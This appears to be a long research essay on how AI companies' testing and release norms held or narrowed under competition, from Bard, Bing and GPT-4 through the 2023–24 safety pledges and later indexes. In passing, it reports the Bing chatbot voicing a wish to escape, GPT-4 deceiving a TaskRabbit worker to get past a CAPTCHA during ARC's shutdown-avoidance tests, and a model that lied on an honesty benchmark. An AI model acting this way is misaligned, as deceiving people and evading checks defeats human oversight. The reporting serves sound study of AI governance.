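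*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation published in Insurance Journal, gives the fullest account of Google's response. It draws on internal documents and the accounts of 18 current and former workers. Google had pioneered much of the underlying research but had no consumer chatbot when ChatGPT arrived, partly because it worried about the ethics of putting one into search. The code red changed that within weeks. According to the employees, Google's leaders thought the public would forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment".

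In December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting of the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles. Google scored products on several measures of readiness. Gennai told the group that child safety would still need a score of 100%, but that fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might need only "80, 85 percent, or something" to launch, rather than 99%. This is an unusually clear example of a company narrowing its tests, because Google kept the requirement whose breach would be most scandalous while lowering one that outsiders couldn't see.

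One Google employee who tested Bard before its launch called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February someone posted "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" to an internal group, where nearly 7,000 people viewed it. In March members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter said Gennai overruled it. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards.

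Gennai disputed part of this. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who chose a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Her account differs on who made the decision, but it does not contradict the reviewers' conclusion or the fact that Google launched Bard despite it. A spokesman said responsible AI remained a top priority, although the team working on it had lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programs, in January's layoffs. Some employees thought Google had tested Bard enough and that it was safer than competing chatbots.

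Google's voluntary release norm kept its chatbots and image generators from the public until the end of 2022, though the norm was arguably already weak. Google's ethics work had been in trouble before ChatGPT. The company pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its ethical AI team, in the winter of 2020–21, and most products never needed an ethics review.

The best evidence that the shock caused the change comes from comparing Google's two decisions. Google kept withholding its image models after Stable Diffusion, which threatened none of its important businesses. But when ChatGPT threatened search, on which the company depends, Google released a chatbot that its own reviewers thought unready. The law had not changed in between and the objections to the technology were much the same, but Google's main business was now exposed. The threat soon became concrete, as Samsung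 was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing as the search engine on its devices.

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, is a milder example of the same pattern. It trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. When it released Claude in March 2023, it explained that the gap between the model and what the public could already use had narrowed. As at the end of GPT-2's staged release, a company could release a model it had held back without having become less cautious.

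### Bing and the Indian test

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, wanted to cause a shock. It invited nearly 100 journalists and analysts to its headquarters for the launch of the new Bing (Oreskovic, 2023). That day, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge about Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance" (quoted in Neuron Makers' *Code Red*).

Problems appeared within days. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, talked with the chatbot for two hours and came away "deeply unsettled", as Mollman (2023) recounted. The chatbot gave its name as Sydney, wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved Roose, and called his marriage unhappy. Fortune (2023) described Microsoft and OpenAI racing to reassure the public. Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns because the worst behaviour came in long ones.

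Dixit (2023), in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's team had warned Microsoft against releasing a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4 too early. Microsoft's general defence was that nobody can perfect such a product in a laboratory. After Digital Trends and others covered the closure of its Ethics & Society team, the company also pointed to its staff, with its responsible AI chief, Natasha Crampton, saying that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time.

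Bing's behaviour shouldn't have surprised Microsoft. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that the company had tested the chatbot publicly in India in November 2022 and that users had already documented similar problems. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models.

A *New Yorker* investigation published in April 2026 went further, reporting that Microsoft ran GPT-4 itself in the Indian test in 2022, against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the Deployment Safety Board, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). The two companies had set up the board to review models before release. Microsoft first denied that the test used GPT-4 and later confirmed it. Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI #16* reproduces the passage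 in which Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the required review was "kind of completely ignored". Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about it from an employee as she left a meeting at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not mentioned it.

Microsoft says in a policy document that the companies established the board's procedures in 2021, well before any law required them, and used them to review GPT-4. This can also be true if the review came after the Indian test. In that case, the procedure existed, but Microsoft could skip it without consequence as long as nobody outside found out.

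ChatGPT appeared on November 30, so it can't explain the test Microsoft was already running in India that month. Microsoft had its own reasons to hurry, mainly the chance to take search users from Google. Its weak testing in 2022 is evidence of ambition and poor oversight. ChatGPT's success could have influenced only the decision to launch widely in February.

### GPT-4's six months of testing

OpenAI handled GPT-4 very differently. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says that training ended in August 2022, when the company also began recruiting outside experts to attack the model. More than 50 took part, about twice as many as had tested DALL·E 2, from fields including cybersecurity, disinformation, law and medicine. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI* (2023) highlighted the specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks among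 them and called the card "unusually explicit".

The experts tested an early version of GPT-4 with few safeguards and later versions with more. OpenAI used their findings to decide which automatic tests to build, retrained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and repeated the process. One tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature, checking suppliers and planning syntheses. With these tools, GPT-4 found purchasable substitutes for a harmless leukaemia drug, and the same method might have worked for something dangerous.

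OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, an earlier model, to answer requests for disallowed content. On a standard set of prompts used to test for toxic output, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, and it acknowledged in the card that users could still get around the safeguards. Even so, the results suggest the safety gains a company gives up when it shortens the period between training and release.

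The outside testing of GPT-4 had serious gaps. OpenAI asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, to test whether the model could copy itself to new computers, acquire money and avoid shutdown. ARC gave the model a small program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. In one exercise, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, and asked for help passing a test that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC concluded that the versions it examined were ineffective at the full task.

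But ARC could not train the model further for that task, as someone determined to misuse it might, and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Both improvements bear on the ability in question. According to the card, a reliable judgement would require more experiments. ARC said its testing was insufficient, and another tester, Aviv Ovadya, concluded that "red teaming alone is not enough", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*.

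GPT-4's system card covered more risks in more depth than anything OpenAI had published before, but the company disclosed almost nothing about how it had built the model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called this a departure from the norm. OpenAI said it withheld the details partly for safety, but it also acknowledged competition as a reason.

### What the forecasters told OpenAI

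OpenAI treated the release of GPT-4 as a possible competitive shock to the rest of the industry. It feared the release would set off a race in which safety standards declined, bad norms spread and AI development sped up. The model's system card calls this "acceleration risk" and gives it as one reason OpenAI spent six months on safety work before the launch.

To study the risk of acceleration, OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong records in prediction competitions and asked them how changes to GPT-4's launch date, publicity and sales strategy would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that several changes would reduce it, including delaying the launch by another six months and publicizing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. A separate evaluation found that GPT-4's main international effect would probably be to increase demand for competing products in other countries.

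OpenAI still released the model in March 2023, when the extra delay would have taken it to about September. The forecasters had predicted an effect without recommending a date, and OpenAI could reasonably weigh other things, such as the benefits to users. But the passage doesn't estimate how much a delay would have helped or explain why OpenAI decided against one, so readers can't tell how it weighed the forecast.

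However, OpenAI says in the card that it learned from recent launches, presumably including ChatGPT's, that avoiding publicity may do little when a product offers a new ability that anyone can use.

By then the argument for waiting had another weakness, because the public had been using GPT-4 for five weeks. Microsoft confirmed in March that the new Bing, released to ordinary users on 7 February, ran on the model. If the *New Yorker* is right, Microsoft had already released a version to ordinary users in India about three months after training ended. Bing used Microsoft's own version, so OpenAI's account of its testing is not false, but the six-month interval applies only to the release of GPT-4 under OpenAI's name.

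This also undid much of the forecasters' second suggestion. GPT-4 was first shown to the public, under another name, at a press event whose host boasted of making Google dance. By the time OpenAI published its worries about a race, Google had declared a code red and announced Bard. A further delay by OpenAI alone would have done little to slow that race while Microsoft kept serving the model, though it might have allowed ARC to test the final version.

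Developers who share a model early can lose control over whether their partners follow its release norms. OpenAI bore most of the cost of testing GPT-4. Microsoft had more to gain from releasing it quickly, since any search users it won would come from Google, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money. The companies' joint safety board was meant to reconcile these interests, but Microsoft reportedly tested the model in India without the board's approval.

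### Release as a way of testing

OpenAI defends its record by arguing that early, gradual public release, which it calls iterative deployment, is itself a safety practice. In its view, no group of testers can anticipate everything that millions of people will try, so the company releases a system to some of them, fixes what goes wrong and then lets in more, learning things it couldn't learn in a laboratory. "You have to learn from contact with reality," Altman told the Washington Post. He also described a feedback loop in which AI and society develop together, so that people have time to adjust. The Atlantic's 2023 profile, *Does Sam Altman Know What He’s Creating?*, reports that he had no regrets about ChatGPT and considered its release a great public service.

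Microsoft vice-president Yusuf Mehdi made the case more bluntly in February 2023, saying, "You have to get it out and test it with people." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes his remark with disapproval. The Decoder criticized the Bing launch but conceded that such models might benefit society only if companies develop them together with the public.

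Some of the evidence supports this. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue, and GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on an internal test of avoiding invented facts. The users' reports clearly helped, though how much is unknown. OpenAI had also learned from earlier use of its models some of the tricks people used to get around its safeguards. Even Bing's failure partly supports the claim, because people outside Microsoft found the problem with long conversations and Microsoft limited it before most people had access.

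The Indian test fits much less well, because users there reported the same kind of behaviour in November and Microsoft launched in February without having fixed it. A company learns from public exposure only if somebody reads the complaints and has the authority to delay the next step. When a rival is about to launch, delaying is what managers least want to do.

DALL·E 2 shows how a developer committed to iterative deployment can treat a warning from testers as a reason to go ahead. Its outside testers had recommended that OpenAI prevent the system from making realistic faces at all. OpenAI declined. Its technology chief, Mira Murati, said that removing the feature would stop the company from learning how to offer it safely. OpenAI asked early users not to share such images, dropped that rule in June 2022 and allowed people to upload real faces in September, citing better safeguards each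 time. Yet the Post's reporter still managed to upload and edit pictures of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, which the rules forbade. Farid objected that it was "not the early days of the internet anymore" and that many of the harms were already known.

The launches were also not all "gradual" in the same sense. DALL·E 2 grew from 200 users to more than a million in about half a year, whereas ChatGPT had no waiting list. OpenAI could fairly answer that it staged the models instead, much as it had with the sizes of GPT-2, since ChatGPT ran on the weaker GPT-3.5 while the company was still testing GPT-4. Even so, OpenAI first learned from real-world use of ChatGPT after the whole public had access to it.

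The argument is also incomplete because it covers only what a developer learns from its own users, not how a launch affects rivals. ChatGPT gave OpenAI data that made GPT-4 safer, but it also led Google to lower its requirements for Bard. OpenAI concedes this second effect in its passage on acceleration. So a release can be a sensible safety measure for the company making it and still reduce testing across the industry. It is impossible to calculate from the public record whether ChatGPT did more good than harm.

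### Verdicts

The table applies the six outcomes to each company's conduct between August 2022 and May 2023.

| Company | Norm | Outcome | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staged release | Held for DALL·E 2, narrowed for ChatGPT | Access to DALL·E 2 grew in steps; ChatGPT opened to everyone at once, though with a weaker model than GPT-4 |
| OpenAI | Documentation | Narrowed | A fuller account of GPT-4's risks, but almost nothing on how OpenAI built it |
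| OpenAI | Pre-deployment testing | Held | Six months' work and more than 50 outside experts |
| Microsoft | Staged release | Held | Bing's chat had a waiting list until May |
| Microsoft | Documentation | Narrowed | An account of Bing's safeguards, but no confirmation of the model until March |
| Microsoft | Pre-deployment testing | Narrowed | The Indian test skipped a required review; Microsoft launched despite OpenAI's warnings |
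| Google | Staged release | Narrowed | Google stopped withholding chatbots, then opened Bard to a limited group |
| Google | Pre-deployment testing | Narrowed | Lower fairness scores and a rejected risk evaluation |
| Anthropic | Withholding a model | Held in 2022, dropped in 2023 | Claude came out once comparable models were public |

The conclusion about Google's testing is the firmest, because the change followed a dated event, the staff involved described it, and Gennai's reply confirmed that senior leaders went ahead after an unfavourable review. The conclusion about Microsoft is firm on what happened but weak on ChatGPT's part in it. Microsoft's documentation was hard to judge. Microsoft (2023) carefully described Bing's safeguards and even defined "grounded" replies as those supported by search results or other sources. But a model card begins with the model's name and version, and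 Bing's users did not have that information for the first five weeks.

We do not judge whether Google kept to its earlier documentation practice. Bard came with disclaimers, which warn people that a product may be wrong but not how often. We leave Stability AI out of the comparison because it had no earlier practice to keep or break.

The companies all kept testing but changed how much a bad result counted. Outsiders could not have seen this change without employees willing to talk to reporters. In July 2023, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic were among the companies that included some of these norms in written pledges to the White House.

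## The written pledges of 2023 and 2024 and how far they were kept

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would follow some of these norms. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The promises were voluntary, but critics could now quote a text that a company had agreed to, when before they could complain only that it had departed from custom.

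### What the companies signed

OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the eight commitments in full. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases of new models, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment, self-copying and bias. They promised a public report on every significant new release, covering the model's abilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety evaluations and adversarial testing results. They also promised to share information about risks, secure unreleased model weights (parameters), reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, study social harms, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

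None of the eight commitments mentioned staged release. The companies also didn't promise to explain how they built their models, so OpenAI could have met the reporting commitment with a document much like GPT-4's system card.

Where the July text mentioned particular models, it applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" meant the day of release, a competitive shock could shrink what a company had promised. A company about to launch the best model on the market would have to test it and report on it. If a rival launched something better first, the company's model would no longer exceed the frontier and would fall outside the pledge, just when the company had most reason to hurry. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version that the later companies signed, instead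 compared each new model with the company's own most advanced one. This closed the loophole but still left out smaller and cheaper models.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that the British and South Korean governments hosted. Nine of them had already signed the White House pledges. The newcomers were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and Elon Musk's xAI. The main new promise was to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards a model needs at each level of risk or ability. The table compares the two texts, using the copy of the Seoul document in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

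| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for major public releases | Risk assessment before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training; outside evaluations also "as appropriate" |
| Documentation | A report on each significant new release | A public account of how the company carries out its promises, unless this would add to risk or give away too much commercial information |
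| Safety framework | No promise | Publication before the next summit, in France in February 2025 |
| Stopping | No promise | No development or release if safeguards cannot keep risks below the company's thresholds |
| Models covered | Those above the industry frontier; from September, those above the company's own best | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models |
| Changes | In force until similar regulation arrives | Approaches "may evolve" if the company explains why in public |
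| Penalty | None | None |

In the Seoul text, companies made a pause commitment, promising not to train or release a model unless adequate safeguards were ready. The text made no exception for cases where a competitor had gone ahead. But each company chose its own thresholds and could later revise them, so it could lower its standards considerably and still comply with the pledge as written.

No one was responsible for checking whether companies kept their pledges. The Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported that some of the July commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so it might have looked into a flagrant breach, but it is hard to prove that a company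 broke a promise to "work toward information sharing". In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul pledges but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

At the first of these summits, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

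### One week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, in May 2024, a day before Google's developer conference. The launch was the company's first big chance to use its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, as OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes. The framework called for tests of whether a model could contribute to catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons.

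Two months later the Washington Post reported on those tests in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush them to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited staff to a party for the product. Testers completed the evaluations in one week, despite complaints from employees.

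A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the evaluations took one week. He said the timing had been "squeezed", that this was "just not the best way to do it", and that the company was rethinking its approach, but he maintained that a week was enough to complete the tests. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that OpenAI had cut corners. She said the company had tested extensively, both internally and externally, to comply with the White House commitments and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

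The preparedness team had also planned around the deadline. It rehearsed the tests for weeks and booked evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the results were alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution, because managers would not have to choose between safety and the launch date. But it could work only if a week of testing was long enough to reveal a problem and someone had time to study the results. OpenAI had warned its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such results and advises the leadership, that it would have limited time.

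OpenAI probably didn't break the letter of its White House pledge. It had promised internal and external red-teaming, but the pledge set no minimum length for testing and no deadline for the public report. The Post's sources said the tests were hurried, not that OpenAI had skipped them, and the employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. OpenAI could have argued that the model fell outside the pledge's scope, but Held's statement treated it as covered. By the standard used for the launches of early 2023, OpenAI's testing narrowed. But GPT-4o's week of testing can't fairly be compared with GPT-4's six months, because the week covered only the evaluations under the new framework.

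There is little evidence that competition from Google caused OpenAI to rush its testing of GPT-4o, even though the model launched a day before Google's conference. The people the Post quoted blamed OpenAI's leaders and culture, and none mentioned Google. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team and resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Companies announce their conferences well in advance, so launching a day earlier looks more like planned publicity than a reaction to a competitive shock. William Saunders, an engineer who had left in February, had already noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. GPT-4o is therefore better evidence of how ordinary rivalry affects testing once a company has fixed a launch date than of how companies respond to sudden shocks.

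### Scoring the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own words. The testing commitment, for instance, became three indicators: internal red-teaming, external red-teaming, and red-teaming that covered every risk on the White House's list.

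That produced 480 pairs of company and indicator. For each pair, the researchers searched documents the company had published by the end of 2024, using an AI search tool to find any they had missed. Leaks and press reports did not count. They gave 1 point if the documents showed that the company had done what the indicator described and 0 if they didn't. Two researchers scored every pair separately and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team then settled the rest. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as companies promising "protecting children" without specifying what that would involve.

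The mean score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Eight companies made no such models and passed automatically |
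| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described their models' abilities; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on social risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Eight showed external red-teaming; only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
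| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Securing model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The figure for weight security is uncertain. Wang and colleagues give 17% in their summary, where Palantir is among the companies with zero, but 23% in their detailed results, where Palantir has full marks. Palantir's score accounts for the whole difference, and weight security ranks last with either figure.

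A score of zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it disclosed nothing. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and scored badly. This matters most for weight security, since a detailed description of a company's defences might help a thief. Some promises also made little sense for the companies that signed them. A company that mostly builds products on other developers' models has few weights of its own to protect. Wang and colleagues accept these points, but they note that at least one company met each weight-security indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed something without harming themselves.

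Companies can less easily excuse gaps in public reporting by saying they did the work without disclosing it, because they had pledged to disclose it. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, information that buyers want and that Wang and colleagues say the market clearly rewards. Only five published safety evaluations. Even OpenAI did not earn the points for reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses.

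The scores can also overstate how well a company kept its pledges. The researchers gave credit for a step in the right direction even if the company contradicted it elsewhere, and a yes-or-no indicator does not measure how thorough a test was. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming at the end of the same year in which it had squeezed GPT-4o's evaluations into a week.

Their method follows that of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual ranking of AI developers by how much they disclose. Its 100 indicators cover the data and computing used to build a model, the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it. These include technical details of the kind that OpenAI withheld about GPT-4, so a developer could keep its reporting pledge perfectly and still lose many points. Like the White House scores, though, the index measures what a company publishes, so a developer could earn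 points for disclosing very careless practices.

### The February 2025 deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check, because it was due by the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. In March 2025, its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies that had published one. Two of the twelve, Nvidia and the start-up Magic, had joined the pledge only three days before the summit, along with the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai (MLex, 2025).

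Ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework that METR counted: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's was a draft, so nine were finished. IBM and Samsung had issued similar documents, which would raise the total to twelve on a generous reading. METR mentioned nothing from Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.

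The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that monitors AI companies' promises, was stricter. It judged that ten of the sixteen companies had failed to fulfil at least one part of the pledge, including Meta, even though Meta had published a framework. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-minus. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, summarises these results as six companies meeting the pledge, four partly meeting it and six falling short.

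Much of the disagreement is about what the frameworks contain. Signatories had promised to set thresholds and to stop if they could not stay below them. METR found conditions for halting a release in eight of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in seven. Excluding Magic, which signed later, only six of the sixteen original signatories had published conditions for halting development, the most demanding step they had promised.

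The deadline seems to have had an effect. In August 2024 METR compared the frameworks of three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), and seven months later there were twelve. Intense competition throughout this period did not stop companies from keeping a promise that was specific, took little effort and was easy for outsiders to check. The pledge had less to do with the strongest frameworks, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023. The number also stopped growing after the deadline, and METR still counted twelve in its December 2025 edition.

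Following a framework is harder than publishing one. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that xAI replaced its draft framework with a fuller version in August 2025, six months late. The new version set a clear rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a coding model because it acts with less supervision.

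OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026. It rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, and critics said this rating required safeguards against misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developer does not intend). OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards were only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. In both disputes, the company that wrote the rule also decided what it meant, and nobody could overrule it before the launch.

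### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in each area from A to F, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

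| Company | Overall (previous edition) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Answered questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (C+) | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (C+) | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (C) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (D) | D+ | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D− (D) | F | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (D−) | F | D− | No |
| xAI | F (D) | D− | D | No |
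| DeepSeek | F (D) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (new) | F | F | No |

It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous levels of ability, and that some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. Anthropic, for instance, dropped its core pause commitment in February 2026. Reviewers wrote that such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Although OpenAI now promised less about how it would act on test results, it rose to first place for risk assessment in the same edition because it ran a broader set of tests and worked more with outside testers.

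Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* raised the objection that the judges were not neutral. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of the reviewers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, share its concerns. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). These concerns probably affect how high the grades are more than how the companies rank. A panel that worries about extinction will mark every company down for lacking a plan to control very advanced AI, and none did better than a D+ on existential safety. The panel has less reason to favour one company over another when grading whether outsiders tested a model before release.

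Mistral complained that the index penalises open-weight models, because the businesses that download them can add safety controls suited to their own needs. It also argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The complaint is partly fair, since one indicator concerns protecting a model's safeguards against further training, which is much harder once anyone can download the weights. But the Future of Life Institute also urged Mistral to publish a full safety framework, which open-weight developers can do, as Meta and G42 have shown. Mistral had promised one at Seoul, and the deadline passed sixteen months before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

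Missing responses make this index hard to interpret too. The five companies that answered the questionnaire all ranked above the four that did not. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may raise a company's grade by filling gaps in the public evidence. Both are likely, and the published averages do not show how much each contributes.

### Rivalry and the scores

The companies in the closest race have the best records of keeping their pledges, which suggests that competition is not the main reason pledges were broken. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google led the institute's index and had the three highest scores on the White House pledges. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74% on those pledges, compared with 41% for the other ten signatories.

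This is a weak defence of competition, because the leaders differ from the rest in other ways. They employ more safety researchers, deal more with governments, and build the kind of model the pledges were about. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign scored higher because their existing practices already suited the commitments. Competition could have lowered the leaders' initially high standards and still left them ahead of Apple and Adobe. Testing this would require scores from before the pledges or before a particular shock, but the White House scores cover only one date.

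The institute's index is better in this respect because it comes out twice a year. Between the last two editions, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai fell, Meta rose, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba kept the same grade. Industry-wide competitive pressure can't by itself explain movement in both directions. The law is a plausible reason for some of the improvement, since several companies published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Some of the decline may be unrelated to release practices, because the new edition added indicators on military use and companies' responses to serious incidents.

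A developer whose policy says it will pause only if competitors do is admitting that rivalry limits its caution. But that admission concerns pauses, which could lose a company its position in the market. The same pressure does not necessarily explain every missing test result or late model card, since a company gives up far less by providing those.

Dates would be more useful than grades for measuring how competition affects these pledges, because a yearly or half-yearly index can give full credit for a document published weeks after the public began using the model. Such a delay occurred with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025. A researcher who recorded when each company finished training a model, began testing it, released it and published its documentation could see whether the time between these steps shrank after a rival's launch.

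## DeepSeek R1 and the releases of 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, China, released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in steps before it answers. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and said it matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 for a fraction of what o1 cost. Over the following weekend, DeepSeek's chatbot became the top free app in Apple's App Store.

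Nvidia's shares fell 17% on Monday 27 January, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman hailed DeepSeek's R1 as impressive*. The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* explained that investors had assumed better AI would always need more computing power, and that the popularity of DeepSeek's chatbot seemed to undermine this assumption. American developers also worried because customers who could download a comparable model had less reason to pay for o1 or wait for its successor. President Trump called R1 "a wakeup call for our industries", as quoted in Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025).

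That night Altman praised R1 on X, promised "much better models" and added, "we will pull up some releases". The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'* quotes the post. Chief executives rarely say openly that a rival's launch has changed their schedule. However, investors were doubting the AI industry that day, so Altman had good reason to promise faster releases. He also didn't name the products or say how much earlier they would arrive.

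### Deep research, six days later

On 2 February OpenAI launched deep research without a system card. The ChatGPT tool searches the web and writes long reports. The next day OpenAI added a note to its announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), saying that it had tested the underlying model, an early version of o3, before launch. It had rated the model a medium risk, the highest rating at which its safety framework then allowed a release. In the note, OpenAI also promised to publish a system card when it opened the tool to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan. It did both on 25 February, 23 days after the launch.

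The launch of deep research was a form of staged release. OpenAI started with subscribers to its Pro plan, who could make up to 100 requests a month. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) says the company did more human and automated testing before widening access. But OpenAI had said the tool needed a great deal of computing, so it had a commercial reason to start small. On 5 February it extended access to Pro users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, still without publishing a system card. The card later called deep research a frontier model, as Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, noted, so OpenAI could not dismiss the tool as a minor product.

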